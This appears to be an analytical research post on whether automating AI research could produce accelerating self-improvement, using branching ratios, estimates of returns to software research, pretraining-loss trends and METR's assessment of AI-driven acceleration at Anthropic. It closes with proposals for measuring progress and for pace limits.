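Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compares self-improvement to a fission pile, the earliest kind of nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. This is a branching process, and its branching ratio m is the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers.

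The first nuclear pile, in Chicago in December 1942, had a branching ratio of about 1.0006, and its activity doubled roughly every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of neutrons, less than 1%, emerge seconds after the fission. Without that delay, its activity would have doubled in a second or two. The branching ratio determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on the delay between generations.

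In AI research, an event would be an improvement, such as a better training method, and m would be the average number of further improvements it leads to. As with avalanches, a chain would average 10 improvements at m = 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and would have no finite average at 1 or above. Near the critical point, even a good measurement of m gives a poor forecast of how far a chain will go. For example, an estimate of 0.95 with an error of up to 0.04 is compatible with any average from 11 to 100.

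Improvements also vary far more in importance than neutrons do, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first, which lowers m. Nobody appears to have measured m for AI research. Economists use a related quantity that is easier to estimate because it compares totals and doesn't require tracing which improvement led to which.

### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems did all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. They count software as having doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much useful thinking. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times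 software doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

If W is the total research to date, the level of software is proportional to W^r. Doubling it means multiplying W by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. While humans do the research, companies have to hire people to supply that work. Once AI does all of it, every doubling of software also doubles the workforce. The time for each doubling is then the time for the previous one multiplied by

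2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 30 days and r stays constant.

| r | New work, compared with the previous doubling | Time, compared with the previous doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
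| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 296 days | Never complete |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 150 days | Never complete |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 121 days | 275 days |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times | 73 days | 81 days |

The outcome in the last column is impossible, because a fixed amount of hardware limits how good the software can get. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches that limit. The first row is more realistic and still dramatic. Five doublings are a 32-fold improvement in under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

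Both m and r have a threshold at 1. A chain of improvements eventually stops if m is below 1, whereas progress slows but continues if r is below 1, because the AI researchers keep working whether or not their last discovery led to another.

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in human effort. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates by Epoch AI. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. That study measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

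That measure, a count of researchers who publish on algorithms, may miss much of the work behind progress, such as improving data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold, though these results may not hold for large models.

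Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of r to between 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the hardware would no longer be growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and either is large enough to move r across 1. Eth and Davidson put the chance of accelerating progress under these conditions between 30% and 60%.

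Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. That estimate mostly follows from the range they chose, because their simulation spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of r, and 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1. A range from 0.3 to 2.7 would lower the figure to 45%.

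### Limited compute, slow training and harder ideas

The historical estimates of r come from periods when researchers had more and more hardware. A growing workforce of AI researchers with fixed hardware might have many ideas and no way to test them. Some methods work only in large models, so new hardware may also have made new easy discoveries possible, which fixed hardware would not do.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that AI researchers could choose experiments better, find errors before running them and stop them sooner. Small experiments can also help researchers predict how large models will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But the reply is weaker if useful experiments have to grow with the best models, because researchers then use the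 saved compute to run larger experiments.

Davidson and Houlden represent the problem by making research input proportional to

(labour)^α × (compute)^(1−α).

With α = 0.5 and fixed compute, ten times as much labour gives only 3.2 times as much research input. In the model, r = λα/β, where λ is lower when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and β is higher when ideas become harder to find at a faster rate. Halving α therefore halves r. The formula assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat. If experiments impose a hard limit, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and an r estimated when experiments limited research less would be too high.

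Slow training is a separate obstacle, because a company may need months to turn a discovery into a better AI researcher. This delay slows self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. If each training run takes k times as long as the one before, and k is below 1, the total time for any number of runs is less than the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. With a first run of two months, this limit is 20 months at k = 0.9 and 8 months at k = 0.75.

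Shortening training runs uses up part of any efficiency gain, though. A company that becomes 30 times more efficient could make its runs three times shorter, but would have only a tenfold gain left for improving the model. Progress accelerates without limit only if r stays above 1 after this loss and k stays below 1. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that retraining would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long, so they expect retraining to delay progress but not block it.

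Through β, r already accounts for the objection that ideas get harder to find. How fast r will fall is still unknown. Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r each time software efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If software could become ten billion times as efficient, which takes about 33 doublings, progress would accelerate for only the first five or six, a gain of about 46-fold, and slow down for the rest. Progress could still be very fast while it slowed. Their simulations give a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in that time.

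### Passing through the critical point or staying there

None of this is self-organized criticality (SOC), even if r or m is close to 1. An argument for SOC in AI research must identify a slow outside drive, like the falling grains, and a restoring feedback, like the loss of grains over the edge.

The outside drive could be new hardware, new staff or human ideas. In a sandpile, the next grain falls only after the avalanche ends, but companies keep adding hardware and staff while the effects of earlier improvements are still spreading. Automation makes the sandpile a worse match, because the more research AI does, the more the system drives itself. Davidson and Houlden's model with fixed hardware has no outside drive.

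The supply of feasible ideas could be one source of the restoring feedback. Fast progress uses up easy ideas and lowers m, while growing hardware makes new ideas feasible and raises m. If hardware grew slowly compared with the pace of discovery, m could drift towards 1 from either side, much as the number of grains in a sandpile drifts towards its critical value. With fixed hardware, nothing replaces the used ideas, so r falls below 1 and stays there. Nobody appears to have tested whether m or r recovers after a burst of progress.

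People might supply the feedback instead. Eth and Davidson suggest that the public could demand barriers when AI progress seems too fast and drop them when it seems too slow. Countries did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic, tightening restrictions as infections rose and relaxing them as infections fell. In many countries, this kept the average number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods.

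Such a response has to be quick. At r = 3, the fourth doubling in the table would take about a week, so software would double many times before a government that needed months could react. Uncoordinated reactions that happened to hold progress near the critical point could count as SOC, but a policy designed to hold it there would be closer to an operator moving the control rods of a reactor.

AI companies have begun to discuss such policies. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a shared measure of AI progress that could inform safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He supports shared measures but sees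 drawbacks in Pachocki's.

Limits like these would slow fast progress but not speed up slow progress, which competition between companies might do. Limiting how capable a model may be also does not limit m, which could be above 1 in a company whose models are well below the limit. Improvements could even accumulate while the limit is in place. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that developers would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lifting the limit could then release many improvements at once.

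The sizes of past chains would help a forecaster if AI research stayed at the critical point, but they would be misleading if m, the average number of further improvements each improvement directly triggers, were rising through 1. Suppose m is 0.5 in the first year and rises by 0.1 a year. The average chain then has 2 improvements in the first year, followed by 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and in the sixth year, when m reaches 1, the average becomes infinite. A distribution fitted to the first four years would be little help in predicting the sixth.

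The trend would be a better guide. The reciprocal of the average chain size, 1 − m, falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.1 over the first five years and would reach zero in the sixth if the line continued. This signal is related to critical slowing down and has the same weakness. If companies switched from partial to full automation within a few months, m could pass 1 before anyone had enough chains to measure the trend.

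### The fall in pretraining loss

The most striking recent evidence of faster progress comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models after this stage, expressed as perplexity, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines that meet in February 2026 describe the results. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. This is more surprising because, under ordinary scaling laws, each further multiplication of compute reduces the loss by less than the last one did.

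Some of the change could come from the measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures account for this. According to the post, an artefact probably doesn't explain the acceleration. The change in tokens also came well before the curve bent in February 2026, so it can't easily explain the bend.

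A stronger objection is that the earlier rate was unusually low. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research and began using its spare compute. An OpenAI executive had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

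In gw's account, progress builds up behind an obstacle and is released suddenly, like an avalanche, but humans did the research and no improvement had to trigger another. The account predicts that the fast decline will end when the backlog runs out, whereas a chain reaction with m above 1 would keep going. The record covers less than a year since the bend, which is too short a time to distinguish the two predictions. gw doesn't claim to have proved the account, but considers it the explanation to prefer unless a better one is found.

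Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan likewise says that loss helps predict a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't cover that later stage. Forecasts based only on loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and a sudden fall in loss need not bring an equally sudden gain in ability.

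### AI's share of the speed-up

Faster progress suggests a chain reaction only if AI caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at this question by outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main result: Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. However, Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check that conclusion.

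If AI did double overall progress, it must have speeded up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, and faster research speeds up only the software. Software progress must therefore have become 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
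3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold increase, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and criticized the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

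The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure, but also a less relevant one. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* (2026), argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

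The second step of Cotra's estimate is the most contested. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If software progress became 2.5 times as fast with the same compute for experiments, labour would have had to rise more than sixfold. If that compute also rose 2.5-fold, labour would have had to rise only 2.5-fold. This kind of correction lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%.

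A change in training method may also explain the faster progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts with later additions, points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. AI agents were too weak then to explain the increase. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, and both companies' trends looked roughly straight before and after the change. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

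This explanation is plausible, but it can't be fully separated from the others. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for answering questions all arrived within a few months of each other. AI could also have helped Anthropic make the change faster. The public evidence supports the claim that progress has sped up and that AI contributed, but it doesn't establish that m or r is above 1.

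### What would show m or r rising

A single doubling in the speed of progress does not show that r is above 1. If equal steps of progress take 12 months, then 6, then 6 again, the speed increased only once. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 3, the speed is still increasing. Even continued acceleration would not prove that r is above 1 while humans do part of the research, because handing more tasks to AI can accelerate progress for a time when r is below 1. To estimate r, developers need records of total research effort, by humans and AI, alongside software progress at a fixed amount of compute.

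Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks the METR assessment is strong evidence that the first stage is stronger than he had believed, but only slight evidence about the second, where a shortage of compute could still hold progress back.

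A simplified example shows why every stage matters. Suppose a 1% gain in capability provides 1.5% more labour, each 1% of extra labour adds 0.5% to research effort, and each 1% of extra effort adds 1.2% to capability. The product of these three numbers is 0.9, so the first 1% gain leads to another 0.9%, and the gains eventually total about 10%. If cheaper experiments raised the effect of labour on research effort from 0.5% to 0.6%, the product would be 1.08 and the gains would keep growing. A developer who measured only the extra labour would not notice the change.

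Experiments could measure m more directly. A company could give similar research teams the same compute but different generations of its models, then count the improvements each team found. If teams with the newest model found no more than teams with last year's, the latest gains in AI would be contributing little to further ones. Companies could also record which earlier improvements each new one depended on. They would have to include discoveries made elsewhere using their published methods, or their estimate of m would be too low.

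The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, offers a small-scale example. METR has sorted its improvements into human and AI contributions. A rising AI share would show that automation is increasing. To show that m is also rising, researchers would need to find that improvements made by AI led to more of the later ones.

Eth and Davidson recommend that companies keep measuring their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. They also propose that companies agree not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent rate, without extra precautions. That rule requires measuring only speed, so companies could adopt it before anyone has a reliable value for m or r.
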